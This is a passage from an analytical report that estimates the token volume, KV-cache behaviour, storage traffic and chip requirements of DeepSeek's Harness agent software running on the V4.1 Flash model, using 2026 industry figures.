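| DeepSeek Harness | November 2026 | 92 trillion | Use of Harness through DeepSeek's official API |
| OpenRouter | 2–8 November 2026 | 30 trillion | Requests it passes on to other companies' models |
| Doubao | April 2026 | over 120 trillion | All use of ByteDance's Doubao models |
| Doubao | June 2026 | 180 trillion | The same |
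| Google | May 2026 | about 103 trillion | Google's total, from a monthly figure |
| China | March 2026 | 140 trillion | National Data Bureau figure |
| China | June 2026 | over 500 trillion | Figure reported by the state broadcaster CCTV |

The April figure for Doubao comes from Cheng's *ByteDance-backed Volcano Engine says Doubao model hits 120t daily tokens* (2026). For Google, PitchBook's *Machine Economy Rising* (2026) gives 3.2 quadrillion tokens for May, or about 103 trillion a day. Harness, with 1.54 million daily users, used nearly as many tokens a day in November as Google did in May. Google has vastly more users, so a company's token total is a poor measure of how many people it serves.

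Figures from 2025 show how quickly the scale has changed. Tunguz (2025), a venture capitalist, cites Google's figure of 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day. He also cites Microsoft's figure of a record 50 trillion in one month in early 2025, or about 1.6 trillion a day, through Foundry, its service for companies that build on AI models. Tunguz's daily figure for Microsoft is about 30 times too low because of a division error. He assumed 5 to 10 trillion a day for OpenAI and Anthropic but called the numbers "estimates from thin air".

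The Chinese totals are hard to reconcile. Organizers of a November conference in Wuzhen were still quoting March's total of 140 trillion tokens a day, according to 央广网's *日均词元调用量增长超千倍 我国智能经济增长态势强劲* (2026). By that total, Harness seems to account for two-thirds of China's use. But 证券时报's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* had already reported in August that the national total passed 500 trillion in June, which would make Harness's share less than a fifth. Some Harness users are presumably outside China, so neither comparison gives a true share.

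The two national figures are also hard to reconcile with Doubao's. Subtracting Doubao's use leaves about 20 trillion tokens a day for the rest of China in March and more than 320 trillion in June. Sixteenfold growth in three months is possible, but a change in what the national figure includes seems more likely.

Token totals also depend on which calls are counted. 凤凰网's June report on Doubao put all calls to models on China's public clouds at 1,944 trillion tokens for 2025, with Volcano Engine handling 49.5 percent, or about 960 trillion. But Cheng reported that Doubao's use doubled in the three months before April, so it was around 60 trillion tokens a day at the start of 2026. At that rate, Doubao would reach 960 trillion in 16 days. The public-cloud count must therefore leave out most of Doubao's use, probably including ByteDance's own apps.

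Estimates of the world total have the same problem. In August, 凤凰网 cited an estimate by Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, that the platform handled about 1 percent of the world's model use. OpenRouter was then processing 28 trillion tokens a week, so the world total would have been about 400 trillion a day, less than the figure reported for China alone two months earlier.

Even OpenRouter's weekly totals may not be comparable with one another. Chinese press reports give 210 trillion tokens for 2–8 November, while OpenRouter's annual study gives 182 trillion for the following week and 250 trillion for the last full week of November. Either use fell by 13 percent in a week and then rose past its earlier level, or the press and study figures measure different things.

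### Does the Harness figure show that agents need more computing?

The Harness numbers support a large gap in tokens between agent and chatbot use. 凤凰网's *六成用户自己造插件* (2026) presented them as the first outside evidence that agents are pushing the demand for computing to a new level, but agents had already overtaken human users on OpenRouter on 6 February.

Harness users are also self-selected. Many installed a new tool because they had long or repetitive jobs for an agent, and an average office worker given the same software might use far fewer tokens. Other agent products have more users. Tencent's WorkBuddy had 32.4 million monthly users in September, according to a report by the research firm QuestMobile that Zhang cites. If a tenth of them were active on a given day and each used 60 million tokens that day, WorkBuddy would use 194 trillion tokens a day, more than all the Doubao models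 combined used a day in June. That isn't impossible, but it is a reason to doubt that 60 million tokens a day per active user is normal for agents in general.

The low price also encourages heavy use. DeepSeek's login credit of 6 yuan, less than one US dollar, covered about two days of average Harness use. On OpenRouter, the average price per token fell by 84 percent between early January and late November, while paid use grew 52-fold and spending grew 8.4-fold.

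Price cuts may now be raising token use by less than they did earlier in the year. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that OpenRouter's measure of price elasticity (roughly, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent) dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. At an elasticity of 1, total spending would stay about the same when prices fell. In the most recent four-week comparison, token use rose by 39 percent and spending hardly changed.

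Low prices can't be the whole explanation, since companies also use a lot of expensive tokens. Uber's chief technology officer said the company's engineers had spent a year's budget for Anthropic's Claude Code in four months, according to an August article by 凤凰网.

Spending is a more cautious measure of demand than tokens. In November, agentic keys accounted for 79 percent of OpenRouter's tokens but 54 percent of its revenue from users' spending on models. Early in the month, a million tokens cost an average of $0.12 on agentic keys and $0.41 on human keys. At those prices, an 8.3-fold gap in tokens is about a 2.4-fold gap in spending.

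Token counts are also hard to compare between companies because each company's models divide text into tokens differently. CGTN reports that Chinese text takes 11 to 64 percent more tokens than English on Claude and GPT models, but fewer on DeepSeek's and Alibaba's. Such differences can distort comparisons between similar totals, but they are far too small to explain a gap of several hundred times between agents and chatbots.

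The claim's weakest step is estimating computation from token counts, because nearly all of Harness's tokens are probably cached input, which takes far less computation to process.

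## How stored results spare the model from rereading

In the V4.1 Flash traffic that DeepSeek described on 1 December, the model processed only about 2,800 of the 98,440 input tokens in an average call. It used stored results for the rest.

### Prefill and decode

A model call has two stages. In prefill, the model processes the input and produces the first token of its reply. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, each with another pass through the model. A 400-token reply needs 399 of these passes, which must run one after another, according to the documentation for PaddlePaddle, an open-source AI toolkit from the Chinese company Baidu.

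Prefill handles thousands of tokens at once, so its speed depends mainly on how fast the cards calculate. Decode handles one token per request at each step, and the cards spend much of the time fetching data from memory. Because these demands differ, many operators run the two stages on separate machines. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at DeepSeek and two Beijing universities, describes this as the standard arrangement.

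Both stages use an operation called attention, through which each token draws on the tokens before it. A language model is a stack of layers, and in a typical attention layer every token gets three lists of numbers: a query (q), a key (k) and a value (v). To process token i, the layer compares its query with the key of each token j up to and including i. This gives each of those tokens a weight, and the layer adds up their values in proportion:

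weight of token j = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) ÷ the sum of exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d) over all m ≤ i

result for token i = the sum of (weight of token j) × vⱼ over all j ≤ i

An attention layer needs a token's query only once, but it needs the token's key and value again for every later token. The KV cache stores those keys and values so that the model doesn't have to process the whole context again for each token it writes.

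The cache can be very large. For a conventional model, SNIA's *KV Cache Storage Offloading* (2025), a talk at a storage-industry conference, multiplies the number of layers by the number of key-value sets per layer and the length of each list, then doubles the result because there are both keys and values. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, eight sets per layer and lists of 128 numbers, with two bytes per number:

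2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 516,000 bytes per token

A context of 98,440 tokens would take up about 51 GB, more than half the memory of many AI cards.

### Why a later call can reuse the results

In the formula, token i draws only on tokens up to i. The key and value of the 5,000th token therefore depend only on the first 5,000 tokens. If another call to the same model starts with the same 5,000 tokens, their keys and values will be the same, and the model can load them instead of computing them again.

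In the invented date-test example, the second call had 13,100 input tokens. The first 10,100 were the first call's input and the model's reply to it, so their results were already in the cache. Prefill had to process only the 3,000 tokens of the file, and in the third call only the 500 tokens of the test result.

When DeepSeek introduced this kind of caching for its API, it specified that only input identical from the first token would count as a match, so repeated text in the middle would not (DeepSeek, 2024). The same paragraph gets different keys and values when different text comes before it, because the lower layers have already mixed information from that text into each token.

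DeepSeek's developer guide, *Context Caching*, adds rules about where a match can end. DeepSeek saves a reusable point at the end of each user input, at the end of each reply and at regular intervals in long texts. If one request contains a financial report and a question, a second request with the same report and a different question misses the cache. The system then detects the shared opening and saves it, so a third question about the report gets a hit. These rules fit the storage design of V4, the previous generation of models. V4.1 Flash probably allows more matches, since it can resume from a stored prefix without a saved copy of the most recent results.

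### What breaks the match

A harness usually puts its instructions and tool descriptions at the start of the context, where a change makes the most stored results unusable. According to a tutorial from the cloud company DigitalOcean, a timestamp, a request ID or a reordered tool list is enough to stop the context from matching what was stored. If a harness put the current time at the top of every context, the 100-call coding example would have almost no cached input, and the model would have to process 11.9 million tokens instead of 218,000.

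If the user adds a tool before the 50th call and its description goes near the top of the input, the model must process almost all of that call's 118,000 tokens instead of 2,000. This one change lowers the cache hit rate, the share of input tokens that are cached, from 98.2 to 97.2 percent over the whole task. The amount of new input rises by about half.

Editing an early message also forces the model to reprocess everything after it, so hiding old tool results to shorten the context has a drawback. If the harness removes the first 2,000-token result just before the 50th call, it saves 2,000 cached tokens on each of the remaining calls, or about 100,000 in total. But the model immediately has to process about 94,000 more tokens as new input, which takes far more computation than cached input. Removing many old results at once is more efficient because the model reprocesses the later text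 only once for a larger saving.

Summarizing earlier conversation also breaks the match and, according to OpenAI's developer guide, can prevent reuse from the first changed token onward. The loss is usually small because the summary replaces most of the text after that point. In the earlier example, the starting context still matches and the new summary is only 5,000 tokens long.

Stored results also expire. DeepSeek's guide gives a lifetime of a few hours to a few days after the last use, and it doesn't guarantee a cache hit even within that time. A cache entry takes seconds to build, so several sub-agents that start at the same moment with the same instructions may each have to process those instructions in full. Switching models mid-task also loses the cache, because another model would compute different keys and values.

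### Why agents have high hit rates

An agent's harness mostly adds text to the end of the context and seldom changes what is already there. The calls also come quickly, so entries rarely expire between them. If every repeated token is a hit, the share of new input in a long task is roughly 2 divided by the number of calls. The coding example, with 20,000 tokens at the start and 2,000 more per call, gives these rates:

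| Calls | New input | Total input | Cache hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0% |
| 10 | 38,000 | 290,000 | 86.9% |
| 43 | 104,000 | 2.67 million | 96.1% |
| 100 | 218,000 | 11.9 million | 98.2% |
| 200 | 418,000 | 43.8 million | 99.0% |

These rates are slightly too low because part of each addition is the model's own last reply, and decode has already computed most of that reply's results.

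Measurements agree well with the formula. In the coding sessions recorded in AgentX, a public benchmark, the median session had 43 turns and the hit rate was above 96 percent, according to vLLM (2026), an open-source project for running language models. The formula gives almost exactly that rate for 43 calls. The coding tasks that Wu and colleagues recorded averaged 157 rounds, with a context of 32,700 tokens and 429 new tokens per round, and had a hit rate of 98.7 percent.

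凤凰网 reports that DeepSeek's own figure is 97.20 percent for V4.1 Flash traffic, which had an average input of 98,440 tokens. The formula gives 97.7 percent for tasks with that average input, so misses must be fairly rare.

Chats reuse less of their input because they are shorter. The input to the first call of any session is mostly new, and a person may stop after one or two questions. DeepSeek published totals for one day in February 2025, when 56 percent of the input was cached.

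If December's 97.2 percent rate applied to Harness, its users would send about 2.6 trillion tokens of new input a day, more than twice the 1.1 trillion implied by DeepSeek's September estimate. Harness's actual rate is unknown because the December figure also covers other software.

The hit rate also explains why reports of a system's speed can differ enormously. In the same December data, a card's prefill throughput is 36 times as high if cached input is counted, though the card does the same work either way. A hit rate of 97.2 percent produces that ratio because only one input token in 36 is new.

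### How V4.1 Flash handles long inputs

DeepSeek designed V4.1 Flash for agents, which take in long inputs and produce short replies. The model's backbone has 552 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Most of them are in groups called experts, and each layer uses only seven experts per token, six chosen from 384 and one that it always uses. The computation per token depends mostly on the number of active parameters, the ones used for that token. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the model has 8 billion active parameters in prefill, when it reads the input, and 16 billion in decode, when it writes the reply.

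The difference comes from a design that DeepSeek calls a causal encoder-decoder. The first 20 of the model's 40 layers are the encoder, and the last 20 are the decoder. In a conventional model, each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer below, so prefill has to run every layer for every new token. In V4.1 Flash, the decoder layers' keys and values for the wider context come from the encoder's final output, so prefill can stop after layer 20 for nearly all the input. In decode, each token goes through all 40 layers.

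The local window is the exception. Every layer attends to the most recent 128 tokens separately from the whole context, and each layer still computes its own keys and values for those tokens. The decoder needs these local results for the end of the input before the model can start writing.

Computing them exactly would be expensive. The top layer's results depend on the previous 128 tokens in the layer below, which depend on 128 more in the layer below that, and so on. Over 20 decoder layers this adds up to 20 × 128 = 2,560 tokens, more than the 2,000 new tokens that a typical agent call adds. DeepSeek runs only the last 128 tokens through the decoder and accepts a slightly different result. For a call with 2,000 new tokens, the savings are considerable:

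- All 40 layers for every new token: 2,000 × 40 = 80,000 layer passes
- Encoder for every new token, decoder for the last 128: 2,000 × 20 + 128 × 20 = 42,560 layer passes

That is 53 percent of the work, ignoring differences between layers. DeepSeek found that the shortcut had a negligible effect on reply quality.

### How the cache shrank to 890 bytes per token

V4.1 Flash stores 890 bytes per token for attention over the whole context, about 580 times less than Llama 3.1 405B. In a conventional model, every layer stores its own keys and values. In V4.1 Flash, 38 layers attend to the whole context, but only four of them store anything for that purpose, and the other 34 read what those four have stored. vLLM's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, a setup guide for the model, lists the four as layers 2, 8, 14 and 20, counting from zero.

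DeepSeek also saves space by storing these results rounded to 4-bit numbers, so two fit in a byte. It trained the model with this rounding, which kept the loss of quality small.

The settings in the technical report account for the 890 bytes exactly. An entry contains 512 four-bit numbers that serve for both keys and values, which take up 256 bytes, plus 32 bytes of scaling factors. It also contains a search key, which the model uses to find relevant entries. The search key has 128 four-bit numbers and takes up 68 bytes with its scaling factors. The total is 356 bytes per entry. The three encoder layers that store results make one entry for every two tokens, and the decoder layer makes one for every token:

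356 × (3 × ½ + 1) = 356 × 2.5 = 890 bytes per token

For each new token, the model uses search keys to score the stored entries, then applies full attention only to the 512 best and the local window. In the decoder, the first search covers the entire context and also picks out up to 16,384 promising positions. Later layers either search only among those positions or reuse an earlier selection.

V4-Flash, the model's predecessor, needed about four times as much fast memory per token and about eight times as much long-term storage. The storage saving was larger because DeepSeek also stopped keeping the local window's results there. Those results had taken up nearly half of V4's stored cache, even though DeepSeek saved them only at the end of each input and each reply. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report, describes a layout that gives them a separate, fixed-size block for each request.

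DeepSeek achieved these reductions in a model considerably larger than V4-Flash that also performs better. Attention over long contexts also requires less computation. When the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million, the computation needed to write one token rises by only a quarter, much less than in V4-Flash.

The shortcuts carry some risk. The search may miss an entry that matters, and the recomputed local results depend on where the cached text ended, so the same context can produce slightly different results. DeepSeek found no systematic loss in its own tests but acknowledges that the model could do worse in situations the tests didn't cover.

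### Where DeepSeek keeps the cache

DeepSeek described its storage system when it released DeepInfer, the software that runs its models, on 20 October 2026. It stores the results for the wider context in 3FS, a file system it developed to spread data over many machines. According to 华尔街见闻's *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架* (2026), the storage can hold about 100 PiB. A pebibyte (PiB) is about 1.13 million gigabytes, so at 890 bytes per token, 100 PiB could hold results for about 127 trillion tokens.

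The local results stay in the machines' ordinary memory for about 180 seconds. That is long enough for most agent calls, and over 98 percent of lookups succeed. If the local results expire, as they would during a ten-minute test suite, the model loads the stored results for the wider context and recomputes the last 128 tokens.

| Stored results | Where they stay between calls | How long | If they are missing |
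|---|---|---|---|
| Wider context | 3FS | 3 days for agents, 7 days for chat | The model processes the text again |
| Local window, encoder | Ordinary memory | About 180 seconds | The model recomputes the last 128 tokens |
| Local window, decoder | Not kept | – | The model recomputes the last 128 tokens in every prefill |

Three days covers a weekend, so an agent can usually resume on Monday morning with the results it stored on Friday evening. DeepSeek recommends that others also keep the cache for at least 72 hours when they run agents, according to 腾讯科技's *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账*. They would have to supply their own storage software, because DeepSeek didn't include its cache system in the release.

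DeepSeek reported peak speeds of 10 TiB per second for reading from the storage and about 850 GiB per second for writing to it. A tebibyte (TiB) is about 1.1 trillion bytes, or 1,024 GiB.

### How much data Harness moves

These figures allow a rough estimate of the data that Harness's cache has to move. If its calls are as long as the average V4.1 Flash call, the number of calls is:

92 trillion ÷ 98,440 ≈ 935 million calls a day

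Each call loads the stored results for its context:

98,440 × 890 bytes ≈ 88 million bytes, or 88 MB

Together, the calls load about 82 million GB a day, an average of 948 GB (about 0.9 TiB) per second.

Call length doesn't affect the total, because fewer, longer calls would load the same amount of data. The estimate assumes that V4.1 Flash handled all the traffic and that every token's results came from 3FS. Some results may still have been in a machine's memory from an earlier call, and about 3 percent of the input was new, so the true figure for V4.1 Flash is probably a little lower. If many users chose a model with a bigger cache, the overall rate would be higher. With V4-Flash's cache, the same traffic would average about 3.4 TiB per second.

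The estimate is about a twelfth of the peak DeepSeek disclosed. Harness is only part of DeepSeek's traffic, and an average is below a peak. DeepSeek also reported that a single cluster was processing 155 trillion tokens a day, which by the same method comes to about 1.5 TiB per second, or a seventh of the peak. Short bursts, other models and additional clusters could help explain the rest of the gap.

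An average of 0.9 TiB per second is still a lot of data. Tom's Hardware reports that Ceph, a widely used rival to 3FS, first reached a read speed of 1.1 TB per second in early 2024, on 68 machines. If its cache were as large as Llama 3.1 405B's, Harness would need about 500 TiB per second, 50 times DeepSeek's peak. At that size, it might be cheaper to reprocess much of the text than to load the results.

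Harness stores each result once and can read it many times, so it needs much less storage capacity than its reading speed might suggest. At a hit rate of 97.2 percent, new input and output come to about 3 trillion tokens a day. Three days of results would take up about 7 PiB, or 7 percent of the storage, before counting any extra copies kept for safety.

### What caching does not remove

Loading stored results can become the slowest part of the work. Wu and colleagues found that cards were often idle during agent tasks because data arrived too slowly. The prefill machines had saturated their connections to storage, while the decode machines were barely using theirs. The researchers let the decode machines load part of the cache and pass it on, which nearly doubled average throughput when serving live requests.

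The study predates V4.1 Flash, whose smaller cache has eased the problem. For the coding tasks in the study, DeepSeek's earlier V3.2 model had to load about 22 GB for every quadrillion calculations. V4.1 Flash would load about 4 GB, assuming two calculations per active parameter for each new token and ignoring attention. The problem may return as hardware changes, since the computing speed of Nvidia's cards has grown much faster than that of their network connections.

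Cached tokens also take up fast memory while a call is running. At 890 bytes per token, a context of a million tokens needs just under 1 GB, and a card may be serving many requests at once. The model also has to search the stored entries for every token it processes or writes. Checking each entry is quick, but at least part of the search has to cover the whole context, so each new token takes more work in a long task than in a short one.

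Uncached input arrives unevenly. Most agent calls add only a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, but a new task or a broken cache match can add tens of thousands at once, and short calls then wait behind the long one. In tests with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, vLLM limited how much of a long input the system processed in one step. This increased total throughput by up to 93 percent, but the long calls took longer to start producing a reply.

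Caching doesn't reduce the amount of output either. According to DeepSeek's guide, the model computes every reply afresh, even when the entire input is in the cache. If Harness produces about 390 billion output tokens a day, the model writes about 420 per call, close to the median of 444 in AgentX. V4.1 Flash generates replies faster by using a small add-on that drafts up to five tokens ahead, which the main model then checks together. The main model still processes every token in the reply, using twice as many active parameters as for new input.

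## How many chips 92 trillion tokens a day would need

Harness's traffic would occupy roughly 2,200 to 6,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT cards, or 850 to 2,400 of a faster card that is probably Nvidia's B200. Without cached input, it would need more than 41,000 of the Huawei cards, even if they all ran at full load all day.

The estimate starts from the average rate:

92,000,000,000,000 tokens ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.06 billion tokens per second

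### The formula

Prefill and decode run at very different speeds, so each needs its own term. Let R be the total rate, o the share of tokens that are output, and h the cache hit rate. Each second brings R × o output tokens and R × (1 − o) input tokens, and a share 1 − h of the input is new. If a card can process P new input tokens per second in prefill, or write D output tokens per second in decode, the number of cards is:

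N = R × [(1 − o)(1 − h)/P + o/D] ÷ u

The last letter, u, stands for utilization, the average share of the cards' capacity in use. For the same workload, a service running at 50% utilization needs twice as many cards as one running at 100%.

The formula has no separate term for cached input, although loading and searching it take some work. P and D include that work if they are measured on calls with long, mostly cached contexts. A benchmark with short prompts would give the wrong values for P and D.

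DeepSeek seems to plan its capacity in a similar way. It adds and removes machines based on how many tokens miss the cache, according to *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, a 钛媒体 columnist's analysis of DeepSeek's performance data.

### The operating data of 1 December

The best source for P is the data DeepSeek published on 1 December, when it released the code that runs V4.1 Flash on Ascend cards. The company said this system already carried large-scale user traffic, according to 财新网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026).

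| V4.1 Flash on Ascend 950DT | |
|---|---|
| Average input per call | 98,440 tokens |
| Cache hit rate | 97.20% |
| Prefill throughput per card at full load, new input only | 26,030 tokens per second |
| The same, counting cached input | 929,600 tokens per second |
| Time to the first output token, median | 277 milliseconds |
| Time to the first output token, 90th percentile | 459 milliseconds |
| Output speed of one reply | 137.9 tokens per second |

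TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes the data as a two-hour snapshot. 大G看科技's *DeepSeek：昇腾每小时118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* (2026) gives the hours as 16:00 to 18:00 on the day of the release, when DeepSeek charges peak prices. Calls at night may be longer or shorter, and their hit rate may differ.

DeepSeek compared the Ascend results with those of a competing card that it didn't name. 大G看科技 believes it is an Nvidia card and puts its prefill throughput at 78,000 new tokens per second, three times the Ascend figure.

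The evidence that the card is an Nvidia Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, is fairly strong. *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026) points out that DeepSeek's code supports only Huawei's Ascend 950 and Nvidia's SM100 chips, the code name for Blackwell data-center cards. In DeepSeek's figures for its attention software, the Ascend 950 runs at about a third of the B200's speed. 钛媒体's columnist found B200 prefill speeds of 79,500 to 87,500 tokens per second in charts from DeepSeek's code repository, slightly above the 78,000 in the operating data. The card could also be a GB200, which uses the same generation of chip.

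Both prefill figures are physically plausible. V4.1 Flash has 8 billion active parameters in prefill, and each parameter needs about two calculations per token. At 26,030 tokens per second, the Ascend card would perform 416 trillion calculations per second, or 52 percent of the 804 trillion that 钛媒体 gives as its rated speed for 8-bit numbers. At 78,000 tokens per second, a B200 would reach only 28 percent of its rated 4,500 trillion. The B200's rated speed is 5.6 times the Ascend card's, but it is only three times as fast in prefill because it uses a smaller share of that speed.

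### Cards for processing the input

Suppose first that all 92 trillion tokens were new input:

- Ascend 950DT: 1.06 billion ÷ 26,030 ≈ 41,000 cards
- Comparison card: 1.06 billion ÷ 78,000 ≈ 13,700 cards

With the hit rate from the December data, only 2.8 percent of the input is new, or about 30 million tokens per second:

- Ascend 950DT: 41,000 × 0.028 ≈ 1,150 cards
- Comparison card: 13,700 × 0.028 ≈ 380 cards

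DeepSeek runs prefill on ordinary machines with eight cards each, according to 凤凰网. The 1,150 Ascend cards would fill about 144 of them.

These numbers assume full load and leave out decode, so they are minimums.

### Cards for writing the output

Decode throughput is harder to pin down. 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), an unsigned brief, gives only a ratio, with the Ascend card at 42 percent of the competitor's throughput. The best source for absolute numbers is 钛媒体, whose columnist read them off DeepSeek's charts because DeepSeek hadn't published the values as a table.

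A card generates many replies at once. At each step it fetches the model's parameters from memory and can use the same fetch for every reply in progress. More replies per card mean more tokens per second in total, but each user waits longer for the next token. The table shows the readings and the number of Ascend cards needed if output is 0.5 percent of Harness's tokens, or 5.3 million tokens per second.

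| Replies per card at once | Ascend, tokens per second | B200, tokens per second | Speed of one reply on Ascend | Ascend cards needed for decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 332 | 1,970 |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 295 | 1,130 |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 210 | 780 |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | about 130 | 630 |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | – | 580 |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | – | 540 |

DeepSeek didn't disclose how many replies each card handles at once, but the speed of a single reply suggests about 64. The live system wrote 137.9 tokens per second, close to the chart's value for 64 replies per card and far from the 210 for 32. 中财网's ratio of 42 percent between the Ascend card's throughput and the B200's is roughly consistent with this, since it falls between the chart readings of 47 percent at 64 replies per card and 38 percent at 128.

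The estimates below therefore use D = 8,400 for Ascend and 17,900 for the comparison card. The second value may be a little low, since it would be 20,000 if Ascend's 8,400 were 42 percent of it. Test conditions also differed somewhat from live service. The charts are based on a context of about 130,000 tokens, roughly a third longer than DeepSeek's average input, and the public code is up to 5 percent slower than the version DeepSeek runs.

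An error of 10 or 20 percent in D has a limited effect, because decode is only part of the total. The output share matters much more. At full load and a hit rate of 97.2 percent, the cards divide as follows:

| Output share | Ascend: prefill + decode | Comparison card: prefill + decode |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,140 + 630 = 1,770 | 380 + 300 = 680 |
| 1% | 1,130 + 1,270 = 2,400 | 380 + 590 = 970 |
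| 3% | 1,110 + 3,800 = 4,910 | 370 + 1,780 = 2,160 |

At 1 percent, writing the output already takes more cards than processing the input. An output token takes about three times as much card time on Ascend as a new input token, partly because it uses twice as many active parameters and partly because decode spends much of its time waiting for memory.

The lowest output share is the most likely. DeepSeek's September estimate of typical agent work implies 0.43 percent, and OpenRouter measured around 1 percent for agents on its platform. At 3 percent, the average Harness user would receive 1.8 million output tokens a day, which is hard to believe even for people who run several agents.

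### Load and daily peaks

No service keeps its cards fully loaded, and DeepSeek's revenue figures for the December data assume 80 percent of full load. 赵 presents the 80 percent as the load on the machines at the time, but 大G看科技 describes it as an assumption in the calculation.

Demand also varies over the day, and there must be enough cards for the busiest hour. We don't know how much Harness traffic varies, but DeepSeek's pricing suggests that the swings are large enough to matter. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reports that peak prices are double off-peak prices. If demand were even, u could be 80 percent. If the busiest hour had twice the average traffic and the cards ran at 80 percent during that hour, u would be 40 percent over the day.

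| Output share | Ascend, u = 80% | Ascend, u = 40% | Comparison card, u = 80% | Comparison card, u = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2,220 | 4,430 | 850 | 1,690 |
| 1% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 1,220 | 2,430 |
| 3% | 6,140 | 12,300 | 2,690 | 5,390 |

The first two rows give the range at the start of this section. The upper end probably overstates the capacity Harness alone takes up, since other work can use the same cards when Harness traffic is low. DeepSeek also shifts capacity automatically between prefill and decode as traffic changes, according to 华尔街见闻, so a surge in one stage doesn't require as many spare cards.

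DeepSeek's revenue estimate of 117.9 yuan per Ascend card per hour, at off-peak prices and 80 percent load, provides a check that doesn't depend on chart readings. At the same prices, a day of Harness traffic with 97.2 percent of input cached and 0.5 percent output would be worth about 6.2 million yuan. Dividing that by 24 hours and 117.9 yuan gives about 2,190 cards, close to the 2,220 from the formula. If decode throughput were half of what 钛媒体's columnist read from the charts, the formula would give about 3,000. The agreement between the first two figures supports the columnist's reading, provided that Harness's mix of tokens resembles that of the December traffic.

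At full load, the average Harness user's 60 million tokens a day take only about 100 seconds of one Ascend card's time, or under 40 seconds on the comparison card. An average call needs about 0.1 seconds of card time for prefill and 0.06 seconds for decode. The user waits longer, close to four seconds for a 500-token reply, because the card is generating dozens of other replies at the same time.

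### If the hit rate is lower

The hit rate is the most sensitive number in the formula. The difference between 97.2 and 90 percent sounds modest, but it raises the amount of new input from 2.8 to 10 percent, more than three times as much. With 0.5 percent output and full load:

| Cache hit rate | Ascend cards | Comparison cards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41,300 | 13,900 |
| 90% | 4,700 | 1,660 |
| 96% | 2,260 | 840 |
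| 97.2% | 1,770 | 680 |
| 98.8% | 1,120 | 460 |

At a 90 percent cache hit rate, Harness would need about 2.7 times as many Ascend cards as in the main estimate, or nearly 12,000 at 40 percent utilization. A rate that low is unlikely for Harness as a whole, since OpenRouter measured 96 percent and DeepSeek's September estimate was 98.8 percent. But a flawed update that broke cache matches could temporarily lower the rate that far. DeepSeek would then need thousands of additional cards within hours, or its users would have to wait.

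Once the cache hit rate is above 97 percent, raising it further matters less. Going from 97.2 to 98.8 percent cuts new input by more than half but the number of Ascend cards by only 37 percent, because decode still needs 630 cards.

### If some traffic uses a larger model

The estimate assumes that V4.1 Flash processed all the tokens, which is more likely than Harness's menus alone suggest. In its September launch announcement for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek said that from 14 September it would send all API requests for V4 Pro, its larger model, to V4.1 Flash until a V4.1 Pro was ready. A Harness user who selected V4 Pro in early November would therefore have received replies from V4.1 Flash, unless DeepSeek had released V4.1 Pro by then.

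If a larger model did handle part of the traffic, the number of cards would rise quickly. V4.1 Flash has about a quarter of V4 Pro's active parameters, according to the model's technical report. Assume that throughput falls in proportion, so each token on the larger model takes four times as much card time. If that model processed a share s of the tokens, the total would be multiplied by 1 + 3s:

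- 10 percent of tokens: 1.3 times as many cards
- 20 percent of tokens: 1.6 times as many cards
- 50 percent of tokens: 2.5 times as many cards

Even the last case would need only about 4,400 Ascend cards at full load. The real increase could be larger, because V4 Pro also has a bigger cache than V4.1 Flash and lacks Flash's shortcut for prefill.

Software changes add a smaller uncertainty. The throughput figures date from December, but the token count is from early November. 赵 reports that DeepSeek updated two of its main software libraries for Ascend at the end of November, so the same cards were probably somewhat slower when Harness reached 92 trillion tokens a day.

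### One cluster and 155 trillion tokens

DeepSeek said on 20 October that the serving throughput of a single cluster was 155 trillion tokens a day, according to a rough translation of 凤凰网's report. Harness's 92 trillion would be 59 percent of that.

It is unclear whether the cluster processed 155 trillion tokens in a day. "Throughput" is a rate, so DeepSeek could have measured it over a few busy hours and scaled it up to a day, much as it later used a two-hour window for the Ascend data. The word "currently" and the accompanying revenue figure suggest live service rather than a laboratory test. The safest reading is that the cluster reached this rate with real users, so its capacity is at least that high. The figure can't be used as DeepSeek's total traffic because the company didn't give the number of clusters or cards.

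The distinction has little effect on the chip estimate. At its average traffic, Harness would fit in one such cluster and leave some capacity unused. If its busiest hour had 1.5 times the average traffic, it would need the equivalent of 138 trillion tokens a day and would still fit. At twice the average, it would need 184 trillion, slightly more than the cluster is known to have handled.

The size of the cluster can be estimated from prices. Franzen gives DeepSeek's off-peak rates as $0.003 per million tokens of cached input, $0.15 for new input and $0.60 for output. With 97.2 percent of input cached and 0.5 percent output, 155 trillion tokens would bring in about $1.56 million a day. DeepSeek reported revenue of $38 per card per hour, or $912 a day:

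$1,560,000 ÷ $912 ≈ 1,700 cards

Harness's share would be about 1,000 cards. With a hit rate of 98.8 percent, the cluster would have about 1,300 cards and Harness's share would be 780. Both shares are much closer to the 850 comparison cards in the main estimate than to the 2,220 Ascend cards, which suggests that the October cluster was mostly Nvidia hardware. They are also in the same range as the main estimate, although this calculation uses none of the throughput figures.

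### Compared with early 2025

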